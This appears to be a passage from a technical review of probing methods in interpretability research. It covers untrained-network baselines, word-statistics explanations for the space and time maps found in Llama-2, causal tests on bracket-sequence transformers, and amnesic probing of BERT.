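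hₜ ← hₜ + α · r · v  for every token t in sentence k

Here v is a direction of length one, r is the median length of the sentences' hidden states at that layer, and α is the strength. With α = 4, the added vector is four times as long as a typical hidden state. Half the passages used random directions, and the rest used directions for concepts such as volcanoes or chess.

At the last token of the prompt, a linear probe predicts k from the hidden state. The model's answer is the digit from 1 to 9 that its output layer scores highest. Chance accuracy is 11.1% for both. Each passage occurs nine times, once with each sentence perturbed, so the text contains no clue to k, and a probe that beats chance must be detecting a trace of the injection.

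At step 0, with the injection at layer 0 and the probe at layer 24, the probe was right in 37.2% of trials, compared with 11.3% with shuffled labels. The table gives the results after training, all at strength 4 with the probe at layer 24.

| Checkpoint | Injection layer | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
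| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

The checkpoint at 8.4 billion tokens comes after 1,000 steps, about 0.15% of the first and longest stage of training. The probe's accuracy therefore rose from 37.2% to 98.3% within those steps, and the model learned to answer later. The order is clear in this setting, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret because Rubin and colleagues fitted each probe on 288 labelled trials, while the model received no examples. After so little training, the model may also be unable to answer any question in this format, whatever its hidden states contain.

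The gap also depends on the layer where the vector is injected. In the same finished model, moving the injection from layer 0 to layer 6 widened the gap from 9.5 to 45.4 points. With a competence threshold of 50%, the model becomes competent during training if the injection is at layer 0, but never does if it is at layer 6. Rubin and colleagues chose layer 0 and strength 4 after a wider search because the released model answered best with those settings. They conclude that a weak score at one injection site does not show a general inability to locate perturbations.

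The strength of the injection changes the onset measured with the probe in a similar way. With a threshold of 30%, the location is decodable at step 0 at strength 4 and at strength 2, where the probe scored 30.5%. At strength 1, the probe scored 18.3% at step 0 and 76.9% after 8.4 billion tokens, so the onset moves to the later checkpoint. At some strengths, probes scored higher on an early checkpoint than at the end of the first training stage.

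### Three random networks without a question

The step-0 result might depend on the instructions and the question in the prompt, so Rubin and colleagues removed both and built three networks with OLMo's architecture and fresh random weights. They injected random directions at layer 6 and read layer 24 at a newline token, which came directly after the nine sentences or after up to 256 tokens of unrelated text.

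| Strength | Directly after the list | After 256 more tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no injection) | 11.5% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 16.9% | 13.5% |
| 4 | 27.4% | 19.1% |
| 8 | 31.5% | 21.5% |

The test trials used sentences and directions that were absent from the fitting data, so the probe could not succeed by recognising either. At strength 8 it scored 30.6% on the eight sentences before the last, so it was not just detecting changes to the last sentence. However, the probes depended on the format of the text. Probes fitted earlier scored between 20.6% and 28.9% on new numbered sentences, but between 11.1% and 12.2% on the same sentences without numbers. Removing the numbers also shortens the text, so this doesn't show that the numbers carry the trace.

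The same experiment on the trained model would have shown how training changes the trace, but its control failed. Without any injection, the probe still scored 14.3% directly after the list and 14.1% after the extra text. Rubin and colleagues could not explain this and drew no conclusion from the comparison.

### Drug-likeness in an untrained network

SynFlowNet is a generative flow network, a type of network that learns to build objects step by step so that better ones come up more often. It assembles molecules from purchasable ingredients through documented chemical reactions. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2026) studied a version whose training reward was a standard drug-likeness score, which combines several simpler molecular properties.

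Linear probes were fitted to predict eleven properties from the network's 256-number summary of each of 32,054 molecules. The probes seemed to show that the network had learned chemistry. They explained 99.6% of the variance in molecular size and 59% in drug-likeness, and they detected halogen atoms perfectly. Their performance fell to chance when the labels were shuffled, so they were not memorising.

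The researchers then repeated the probes on an untrained copy of the network, and every score was within 0.036 of the trained network's. Although training had rewarded the network for drug-likeness, the probe explained almost the same share of variance in that property without training (0.581) as with it (0.586), a difference well within the variation between data splits. The probes for size and weight scored slightly higher on the untrained copy.

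A S and colleagues also fitted probes to simple chemical descriptors, without using a network. When the test molecules had different core structures from the fitting molecules, the network's summaries predicted drug-likeness better than the descriptors did, by 0.019. A researcher without the untrained copy for comparison could easily have mistaken this advantage for learned knowledge. However, the team did not test the untrained copy on this harder split, so learning may still have played a small role.

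The control also used only one random initialisation, and the researchers had only the saved summaries to work with because the trained network's weights no longer exist. But a larger sample of random networks is unlikely to turn a gap of 0.005 into an important one.

Training changed the network's behaviour, since only the trained version can generate molecules with high scores. These probes don't detect the change because every property they predict is a fixed function of the molecule's structure, which the network receives as input.

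### Why random weights preserve the input

A random layer mixes its inputs without erasing the differences between them. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix M with m rows, whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/m. For two inputs x and y, each row turns the difference x − y into a random number whose square averages ‖x − y‖²/m. Summing over the m rows gives

‖Mx − My‖² ≈ ‖x − y‖²

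with a typical relative error of √(2/m). At OLMo's width of 5,120, that is about 2%. If M is also reversible on the data, every linear probe on x has an equally accurate counterpart on Mx, so random mixing alone costs a linear probe nothing.

Real layers also apply a nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, proved that the input to such a layer can still be approximately recovered from its output. The error bound is proportional to ω/√m, where m is the layer's width and ω grows with the number of dimensions the data occupy, so wide layers preserve low-dimensional data well. However, the ReLU draws inputs closer together. It shrinks angles of up to 45 degrees by about 5% and reduces a right angle to about 71 degrees. After many such layers, the inputs would be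 hard to tell apart.

Residual connections counteract this loss by keeping the original input vector as one term of every hidden state. How well this works depends on the size of the other terms. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* shows that the hidden states of different tokens become more alike with depth unless the residual connections are suitably scaled.

In the extreme case, which this 2022 paper calls rank collapse, a network's hidden states no longer distinguish one token from another. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) derives how strong the residual connections and how large the initial weights must be to prevent it. An untrained baseline therefore depends on the initialisation scheme as well as the architecture.

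A trace reaches unperturbed tokens through attention, which mixes information from earlier positions into later ones even when its weights are random. Rubin and colleagues confirmed this by blocking later tokens from attending to the perturbed sentence in all layers after the injection, which reduced the change at those tokens to exactly zero. The trace weakened as more text followed, which may be because random attention has no learned preference for the relevant sentence.

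A random layer can also make a variable easier to decode than it was in the input. In the untrained digit network that Alain and Bengio probed, the largest drop in error came at the first ReLU. A linear probe on the raw pixels can draw only flat boundaries between the digits. After a random matrix and a ReLU, the probe's flat boundaries correspond to bent ones in the original pixel space, which separate the digits better.

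Untrained layers can help a probe only to a limited extent. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze all of a random transformer except its output layer, which amounts to fitting a linear probe on the last hidden state. The task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 199. The output layer got 47.9% of the examples it was fitted on right, but only 0.4% of new ones, no better than guessing. When Zhong and Andreas trained the input embeddings as well, accuracy on new examples reached 100%. The frozen layers could support the computation, but only with a suitable encoding of the numbers, which had to be learned.

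### The size of the probe's training set

The baseline also depends on how many examples the probe is trained on. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, showed this for part-of-speech tags in recurrent networks. They trained probes with one hidden layer on all of the labelled sentences, a tenth of them, or a hundredth. The table compares the first layer of an untrained network with the first layer of a language model trained on 63 million sentences. The second column shows the accuracy of giving each word its most frequent tag.

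| Share of labelled sentences | Most frequent tag | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9% | 93.7% | 96.7% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 96.0% |
| 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |

Training appears to add 3 points with all the labels and 20 points with 1% of them. At a 90% threshold, part of speech counts as represented from step 0 with the two larger label sets, but only from later in training with the smallest.

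Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorising combinations of neighbouring words and their tags, and memorising them takes many examples. To check, they fitted probes to identify a nearby word from a hidden state, and these probes did better on the untrained networks than on any trained one. Training did, however, make parts of speech easier for a probe to learn from few examples.

This complicates the subtraction of a baseline. The probes probably reach 96.7% on the trained network and 93.7% on the untrained one in different ways, so the 3-point gap doesn't measure what the network learned. Fitting the probes on several amounts of data reveals how the two differ. Voita and Titov's description length captures the same idea in a single number, and it separated trained from random ELMo weights more sharply than accuracy did.

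### A search that found almost nothing

Random networks don't yield every kind of variable. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, searched language models for 175 concepts, such as animals, emotions and professions. They fed in words one at a time and recorded only the sign of each number in the hidden state. A concept counted as found if the sign of at least one number separated its words from the rest of the vocabulary with a score of 0.75 or more. Picking the best of thousands of numbers inflates the score even for randomly chosen words, but in the trained models 95% of random word sets scored below about 0.65.

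In trained models the search found nearly all the concepts. In randomly initialised copies of three models, it found none in two and 11 in the third. A second search, which grouped words without using a list of concepts, started from 200 words in each random copy. It returned a single group: "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding". Nalagatla and colleagues used one random initialisation per model, but the difference between the trained and random models is large.

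The method is part of the reason, since it reads each number separately and fits no weights. The choice of variable probably matters more. An untrained language model gives every word an unrelated random vector, so nothing in the input makes "cat" resemble "dog" and the random layers have no resemblance to preserve. By contrast, information about a molecule's atoms enters the network with the input, and information about an injected vector's location enters through the injection itself.

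A different kind of search also supports this reading, although its main result seems to contradict it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each hidden state from a few active features out of a large learned set, to the Pythia language models. They had another language model describe each feature, then tested how well the descriptions predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. But the random networks' features mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while the trained networks' features became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

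Heap and colleagues also found that copies whose random weights matched the overall size of the trained weights resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 checkpoint did. The step-0 checkpoint is still the right baseline for dating when a representation formed, because training started from its weights.

### Dating the rise above step 0

Let A₀ and Aₛ be the probe's accuracy at steps 0 and s, measured with the same probe, data and layer. Only the difference Aₛ − A₀ could be due to training. An onset threshold should therefore exceed A₀ by more than the accuracy varies between random initialisations. Neither main experiment measured that variation for its step-0 comparison, because the drug-design study used one untrained network and the OLMo checkpoints come from one training run.

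A baseline can be so high that any rise is too small to measure. *Learning to Read Out* gives an example from language models asked to compare numbers.

In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), probes for such comparisons already scored between 0.86 and 0.89 at step 0. The same individual numbers appeared in both the fitting and test data, so a probe could learn a value for each number from its token. Keeping some numbers out of the fitting data would lower this baseline and make any later learning easier to see.

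A network can learn something that the probe cannot detect, as the drug-design network did, so it may have learned even if probe accuracy does not rise. When accuracy does rise, the network may still not use what the probe reads. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as a mismatch between measurement and claim, in which researchers measure linear decodability but report that the network computes the concept. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. Comparing a trained network with a random one removes many such false findings but does not test whether the trained network uses what the probe reads.

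In OLMo 3, probe accuracy after 8.4 billion tokens was 61 points above the step-0 baseline, while the model answered at chance. Both scores are high in the released model, but its answers may still depend on a different trace of the injection from the one the probe reads. Rubin and colleagues blocked attention to show how the perturbation travels, but they did not ablate the directions that their probe reads.

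## Places and dates recovered from word statistics

Probing an untrained network (the step-0 baseline) shows what a probe can read from the input alone, but it can't reveal the effect of associations between words, which the network learns only in training. If a probe can read a fact about the world from those associations, it will score above the baseline even though the network has learned only which words tend to occur together. This possibility is central to a dispute about Llama-2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023.

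### Linear maps in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, concluded that Llama-2 learns linear representations of space and time, which they called "basic ingredients of a world model". They compiled six datasets of names with known positions or dates. The largest two contain 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures with their years of death. They ran each name through the model, saved the hidden state at the name's last token, and fitted a linear probe at each layer by ridge regression:

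Ŵ = argmin_W ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Each row of A is the hidden state for one name, Y holds the coordinates or years, W holds the probe's weights, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The score is R², computed on held-out names:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

A probe scores 1 if its predictions are perfect, 0 if it does only as well as always predicting the average, and below 0 if it does worse. For places, the probes reached 0.88 on the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.91 on the 70-billion-parameter one. For years of death, they reached 0.79 and 0.84. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones.

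Gurnee and Tegmark objected to their own result that a probe could produce what looks like a map even if the hidden state contained only a marker for each country. The probe could give each marker a weight equal to that country's average latitude, which would put every French town at the centre of France. The geometry would then come from the labels used to fit the probe.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. For each place, they then measured the share of all places whose predictions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Guessing would give 0.5. For the largest model, the share rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence and acknowledge that a hierarchy of markers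 could produce it. For example, a marker for southern Europe would help to place Portugal even if the probe had been fitted without any Portuguese towns.

### Why word statistics contain coordinates

Static word vectors, such as GloVe and Word2Vec, give each word one vector based on which other words occur near it in a large body of text. The vector is the same in every sentence. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why positions and dates are linearly decodable from such vectors. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur near each other. The vectors encode the strongest patterns, or eigenvectors, of a matrix that is approximately

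Mᵢⱼ = log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

An entry is positive when two words occur together more often than chance. Suppose that for the names of years, the entry depends only on how far apart the years are. The eigenvectors are then waves along the timeline, and the slowest waves have the largest amplitudes. A linear probe can recover a position x by adding waves together. On a repeating scale from −1 to 1, the sum is the Fourier series

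x = (2/π)(sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

The slowest wave accounts for 6/π², or 61%, of the variance in x, and the slowest three together account for 83%. Rough position is therefore easy to decode, while fine detail depends on many faint waves. A timeline has ends, so its waves have slightly different frequencies, but Karkada and colleagues still found the predicted decline in error when they decoded years from vectors trained on Wikipedia.

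The associations don't depend on sentences that state the fact. After Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two month names, the months still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words, such as "ski", occur more often with some months than with others.

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) found that the vectors of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", while those of western places are closer to the names of American universities. A place's similarity to a single word correlated with its latitude or longitude at up to 0.45.

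### The same probes without a transformer

Barenholtz reran the probes on places and historical figures, replacing the hidden states with static word vectors. Each name was represented by the average of its words' vectors, so even word order was lost. The probe and the split between fitting and test data stayed the same. Barenholtz also extracted hidden states from Llama-2-7B, reproducing the published scores to within 0.01, and from the smaller Pythia-2.8B. The table shows R² on the same held-out names.

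| Representation | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Llama-2-7B, input embeddings averaged over the name | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-2.8B, hidden states | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B, hidden states | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Word vectors account for about half the variance, so an R² of 0.5 is no evidence of a map. Llama-2 does much better. It still scored 0.86 and 0.87 on coordinates when its hidden states were reduced from 4,096 dimensions to 300, the size of the word vectors, so the number of dimensions doesn't explain its advantage. Its averaged input embeddings, the vectors it assigns to tokens before any layer processes them, scored about as well as the word vectors, so the advantage must come from its layers.

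The place names supply some of the signal. About a quarter of them included a state or province, and Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote "Dallas County, Iowa" as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token would not name the state. But an average of the word vectors still includes "Iowa", and a transformer's attention can carry that information to the last token.

Model size also matters. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) compared Word2Vec with five transformers on 3,527 cities. Linear probes on Word2Vec cut the error by 50% relative to shuffled coordinates, and probes on the transformers cut it by 36% to 56%. Gurnee and Tegmark attributed the transformers' weak result to their small size, and the scores for Llama-2 support this explanation.

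### Vectors for entities instead of words

Averaged word vectors can't separate two places with the same name, so Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector. Each vector is based on the words around links to the article and on the articles it shares links with. These vectors cover 89% of the places and 63% of the figures. The next table compares all representations on held-out items from the places and figures covered.

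| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entities | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 |

For years of death, the entity vectors' R² is statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2's. For coordinates, their R² is about 0.11 lower than Llama-2's and matches Pythia's, but Pythia's median error is less than half that of the entity vectors. R² weights large errors heavily, so Pythia probably places most items fairly well and a minority very badly.

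Barenholtz acknowledges that the comparison favours the entity vectors in two ways. They are already matched to the correct entity, whereas a transformer has to identify it from the name, and they were fitted to Wikipedia, which is also the source of the place names. The result still shows that associations attached to the right entity are enough for a high score, without any processing of context.

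### Sorting into countries and ordering within them

Differences between countries account for 96% of the variance in latitude and 97% in longitude. Differences between centuries account for 99.6% of the variance in year of death. Barenholtz therefore calculated scores for an oracle, which is given each item's true country or century and always predicts the average for that group. The country oracle scored 0.96 on latitude and 0.97 on longitude, higher than any Llama-2 model, even though it puts every place in a country at the same point. The century oracle scored 1.00 on year of death, after rounding.

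A map should also put places within a country in the right order. To measure this, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true values and correlated what remained. For latitude, the correlation was 0.35 for Llama-2, 0.20 for Pythia and 0.06 for GloVe. For longitude, it was 0.23, 0.12 and 0.05. Within centuries, no representation's correlation exceeded 0.14. When Barenholtz discarded all order within countries by replacing each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude.

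Barenholtz concludes that the transformers' advantage lies mostly in assigning items to the right country or century, which richer word associations could also improve. One of the paper's controls makes this less clear. Barenholtz took Llama-2's hidden states, removed everything that the country label linearly predicts, and fitted a new probe to the rest. R² fell to 0.01, but the correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude.

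Llama-2's hidden states therefore contain much more geographic order within countries than the original probe revealed. That probe minimised total error, and almost all the variance lies between countries, so using finer information would have reduced its error very little. A correlation of 0.55 accounts for about 30% of the variance within countries but adds only about 0.01 to R². Also removing the part shared with static word vectors left correlations of 0.46 and 0.39, so a linear map from averaged word vectors cannot account for most of this order. The order within countries is better evidence for a map than an R² of 0.88, although markers for states and provinces could also produce it.

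Every representation failed a harder test, in which whole continents were left out when fitting the probe. Llama-2 scored −0.22 on latitude and −0.64 on longitude, and the entity vectors scored −0.03 and −0.68. With the Americas left out, Llama-2's median error in longitude was 152 degrees. The probe then had hardly any western longitudes to fit and had to extrapolate. Its linear scale also puts 180° east and 180° west at opposite extremes, although they are the same line on the globe. But if the hidden state had one longitude direction shared by all places, a probe fitted to the other continents should have come closer. The failure is more consistent with separate markers for countries and regions than with a shared direction.

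The transformers did slightly better on dates. When Barenholtz left each of five historical periods out of the fitting data in turn, Llama-2 scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while the static vectors scored between −0.27 and −0.11. This is weak evidence that the transformers have a timeline that the static vectors lack. Llama-2's score was still far below the 0.78 it reached when the fitting data covered all periods.

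### Interventions on places and dates

Static vectors have no later layers, so they can't show whether a transformer uses what a probe decodes. Gurnee and Tegmark tested a single neuron in Llama-2-7B whose activity correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts that ended by saying a work was written in "19". Fixing the neuron at different values could change the predicted decade for all three works they tested. They also ran nine other neurons from the same layer for comparison.

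Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited city representations in GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters) and then had it name the city's country. Moving the hidden state so that a probe's prediction came closer to the true coordinates raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points. An edit in the opposite direction cut accuracy by about 50 points, to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because the model was already close to its best. They report no random edits of the same size for this test, so general damage to the hidden state may explain part of the fall.

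Such experiments can establish causal use, but they don't show whether the model uses a map or word associations. A marker for Japan would also help the model name Tokyo's country, so damaging it would lower accuracy even if the model had no map.

### A window of observations can contain the state

Li and colleagues require that a learned world model not be as easy to recover from the input as from the network, and they illustrate this condition with word co-occurrence. They say more work is needed before anyone can call the maps in Llama-2 a learned world model. This argument needs care, because the tokens of a single place name contain no co-occurrence statistics, so the network has to learn them from its training text. Static vectors show that learning these statistics doesn't require processing context.

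The other example, Takens's theorem, concerns information that a single input already contains. Under mild conditions, a window of 2n + 1 successive readings from one sensor corresponds smoothly and one-to-one to the state of an n-dimensional system.

A weight bouncing on a frictionless spring shows how simple the recovery can be. Its state consists of its position and velocity, and the sensor reports only the position y. If the weight moves through ω radians of its cycle between readings, its velocity is

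v_t = ω(y_t cos ω − y_{t−1}) / sin ω

A linear probe can decode the velocity exactly from two successive readings, without a network. In other systems, the relation between the window of readings and the state may be nonlinear. A linear probe would then fail on the readings but might succeed on a trained network that has made the relation linear. Fitting the same probe to a window of raw inputs distinguishes these cases. If that probe also succeeds, the point in training when the probe starts to succeed on a transformer may only mark when attention began to copy recent readings to the probed position.

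### Dating word associations

Karkada and colleagues cite several studies in which language models learned correlations between pairs of tokens before more complex ones. A probe for coordinates may therefore succeed early in training only because the model has learned these pairwise correlations.

How early depends on the text. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, followed 24 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, through checkpoints of the OLMo models. For each relation they approximated the model's computation by a single linear map,

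o ≈ Ws + b

where s is the hidden state of the subject ("France") in a middle layer and o is the last hidden state, from which the model produces the answer ("Paris"). They then used the map to edit s and checked whether the model gave another subject's answer.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and answers had occurred together in the training text so far. Relations whose pairs had co-occurred more than about 1,000 times on average had success rates above 90%, whatever the stage of training. The 1-billion-parameter model needed about 4,000 co-occurrences. Pairs that occur together once every 100 million tokens reach 1,000 co-occurrences after 100 billion tokens, while pairs ten times rarer take a trillion. The point at which a linear representation forms can therefore depend more on the composition of the training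 text than on any general stage in the model's development.

Neither representation nor competence always came first. For matching foods to countries, edits succeeded 65% of the time at a point in training when the model answered only 42% of questions correctly. For matching stars to constellations, the finished model answered 84% correctly, but edits succeeded only 44% of the time. The stars and their constellations had occurred together only about 21 times on average in the training data.

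Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, fitted probes for linguistic properties to about 62 checkpoints of the language model RoBERTa and, for comparison, to static GloVe vectors and random vectors. The RoBERTa probes made 97% of their total improvement in the first 20% of training. The scores for GloVe and random vectors stay constant, so they show whether a checkpoint surpasses finished word vectors but not how much its own embeddings contribute.

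A better baseline for dating is a probe on the input embeddings at every checkpoint, averaged over the tokens of each name. With Hₛ for the hidden states at step s and Eₛ for the averaged embeddings, the quantity to follow is

gain(s) = R²(Hₛ) − R²(Eₛ)

In the finished Llama-2-7B, the gain is 0.35 for latitude, 0.28 for longitude and 0.26 for year of death. Barenholtz probed only finished models, so we don't know at which training step these gains appeared. If both scores rise together early in training, the rise marks when the model learns word associations. A later gain would show that the layers contribute something, but that contribution could still consist of associations with the whole name, like those in the entity vectors.

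Gurnee and Tegmark suggested searching the checkpoints for a point where markers for individual places become a coherent geometry. Overall R² can't identify that point, because perfect country markers can produce an R² of 0.96 without any geometry. Tracking the order of places within countries and the results for held-out continents would be more informative.

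## Bracket sequences and the test of whether decodable signals are used

Researchers can most easily test whether a network uses a variable that a probe can read when they know every variable that a solution to the task might need. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) uses one such task, sequences of balanced brackets.

### The Dyck language

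In a balanced sequence, each opening bracket has a closing bracket of the same type, and the bracket that opened last closes first. For example, ([{}]) is balanced but ([)] is not. The Dyck-(k, m) language is the set of all balanced sequences with k types of bracket and at most m brackets open at once.

Sharma and colleagues looked for three variables. Depth is the number of brackets not yet closed, which runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 through ([{}]). The top of the stack is the most recent of these unclosed brackets. After ([{} it is the square bracket, so only a square bracket can close next. Distance is the number of steps between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms.

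The sequences are random, so a network usually can't tell whether the next bracket will open or close. But if it closes, the top of the stack determines its type. Sharma and colleagues scored their networks on closing brackets that come at least ten positions after their partners. The networks had two layers with one attention head each. On the base task, with 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10, they scored between 98.2% and 100%. Four harder versions used up to 40 types and a depth of 18.

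Linear probes on the last layer's hidden states predicted depth with a correlation of 0.67 and distance with a correlation of 0.35. The distance probe had an R² of −0.17, so it recovered only a rough ordering. A probe for the top of the stack was right every time, even on sequences much longer or deeper than those it was fitted on. The second layer's attention also showed the top of the stack, with about 98% of its weight on the matching opening bracket.

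The depth signal, the attention to the matching bracket and task accuracy had all levelled off by step 5,000 of 500,000. Sharma and colleagues describe the signals as recoverable before the task has fully converged. But task accuracy was also close to its ceiling by that step, so the timing doesn't show whether the signals or the accuracy came first.

### Removing directions and blocking attention

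Sharma and colleagues then removed the directions that the probes read. If P is the projection onto those directions, the edit turns a hidden state h into

h′ = h − αPh

with α = 1 for complete removal. Removing depth cost no accuracy in the harder versions of the task. For distance, they varied the number of directions and compared each edit with removing equally many random directions from the 64-dimensional hidden state. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

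| Directions removed | Distance directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 30.1 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 75.1 |

Removing up to eight distance directions had almost no effect, while removing random directions did a lot of damage. A random direction overlaps a little with every other direction, including those that separate the bracket types, and the distance directions apparently don't overlap with those. The results for 16 and 32 directions are harder to interpret because the standard deviation was about 45 points.

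The null result for depth is partly due to the score. The type of a closing bracket depends only on the top of the stack, so the score can stay high even if the network uses depth for something else. For example, a network needs depth to recognise that ten brackets are open and the next one has to close, but the score doesn't measure this. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* reports the opposite result on counter languages, another family of formal languages. It also used a probe to find a direction for stack depth, but removing that direction reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

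Sharma and colleagues tested the top of the stack by intervening on attention. An attention head gives every earlier position a score, the softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the head averages information from those positions using the weights. They set the score of the matching opening bracket to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. Accuracy fell by 96.7 points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a randomly chosen position instead.

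This random control is weaker than the one for distance. The matching bracket receives nearly all the weight, so blocking a random position removes almost none. Blocking the matching bracket also forces the head to put its full weight on wrong positions, which hardly ever happens in normal operation.

Patching provides better evidence. Sharma and colleagues replaced an opening bracket with one of another type, which made the network predict the wrong closing bracket. They then restored hidden states from the original run at the position of the prediction. Restoring the state just before the second layer's attention repaired essentially none of the errors, and restoring it just after repaired all of them. The second result was guaranteed, as they point out, because everything after that step depends only on the restored state. The first result shows that the type of the opening bracket had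 not yet reached this position and that the second layer's attention brings it there.

### Properties that the task does not need

Evidence that networks encode more than they use predates the bracket study. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They built training sets in which one property never varied. In one, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the three answers. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples of the full dataset, then probed both sets of networks with sentences in which the property did vary.

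The results were almost identical. For a recurrent network that averages its hidden states, the probe for tense scored 82.8% after training on past-tense sentences only and 82.9% after ordinary training. The probe for subject number scored 78.8% and 79.5%, and the probe for object number scored 75.5% and 76.1%. Guessing would give 50% in each case.

Most of this information came from the GloVe word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probe for tense scored 63.1% after one kind of training and 63.8% after the other. The two kinds of training still gave nearly the same result, but neither added much information.

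If tense does not vary in the training set, training does not push a network to use tense or to discard it. Ravichander and colleagues therefore also tested a property that varied at random. The task was to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and half the strings, chosen at random, contained a "c" somewhere after the first letter. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe detected it well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden states solved the task equally well but kept less information about the "c".

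A property may therefore become decodable for reasons unrelated to the task, such as spare capacity or earlier training on something else.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use in BERT by removing a property from the hidden states and measuring how well the model still predicted words. They first fitted a linear classifier, with weight matrix W, to predict the property. They then projected every hidden state onto the nullspace of W, which contains the directions that the classifier can't read:

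h ← (I − W⁺W)h

where I is the identity matrix and W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. A new classifier can usually still find the property, because it leaves traces in other directions. Elazar and colleagues therefore fitted another classifier to the projected states, removed its directions as well, and repeated this until a classifier scored within one point of always guessing the most common label. Finally, they passed the cleaned states to BERT's output layer.

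The table shows the results when the word to be predicted was visible in the input. BERT's accuracy was 94% before any removal.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
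| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.085) between probe accuracy and the effect of removing the property. They conclude that a high probe score doesn't imply that the model uses the information.

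The missing correlation is weaker evidence than the result for phrases. The six losses are in exactly the same order as the number of directions removed, and removing 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional hidden state is enough to reduce accuracy to 12.3%. Subtracting the loss from random directions leaves 44 points for the 45 tags, 28 for the 12 tags, 9 for named entities, 5 for grammatical relations and none for phrase boundaries. The rank correlation with probe accuracy then rises to about 0.6, although six properties are too few to establish a correlation or rule one out.

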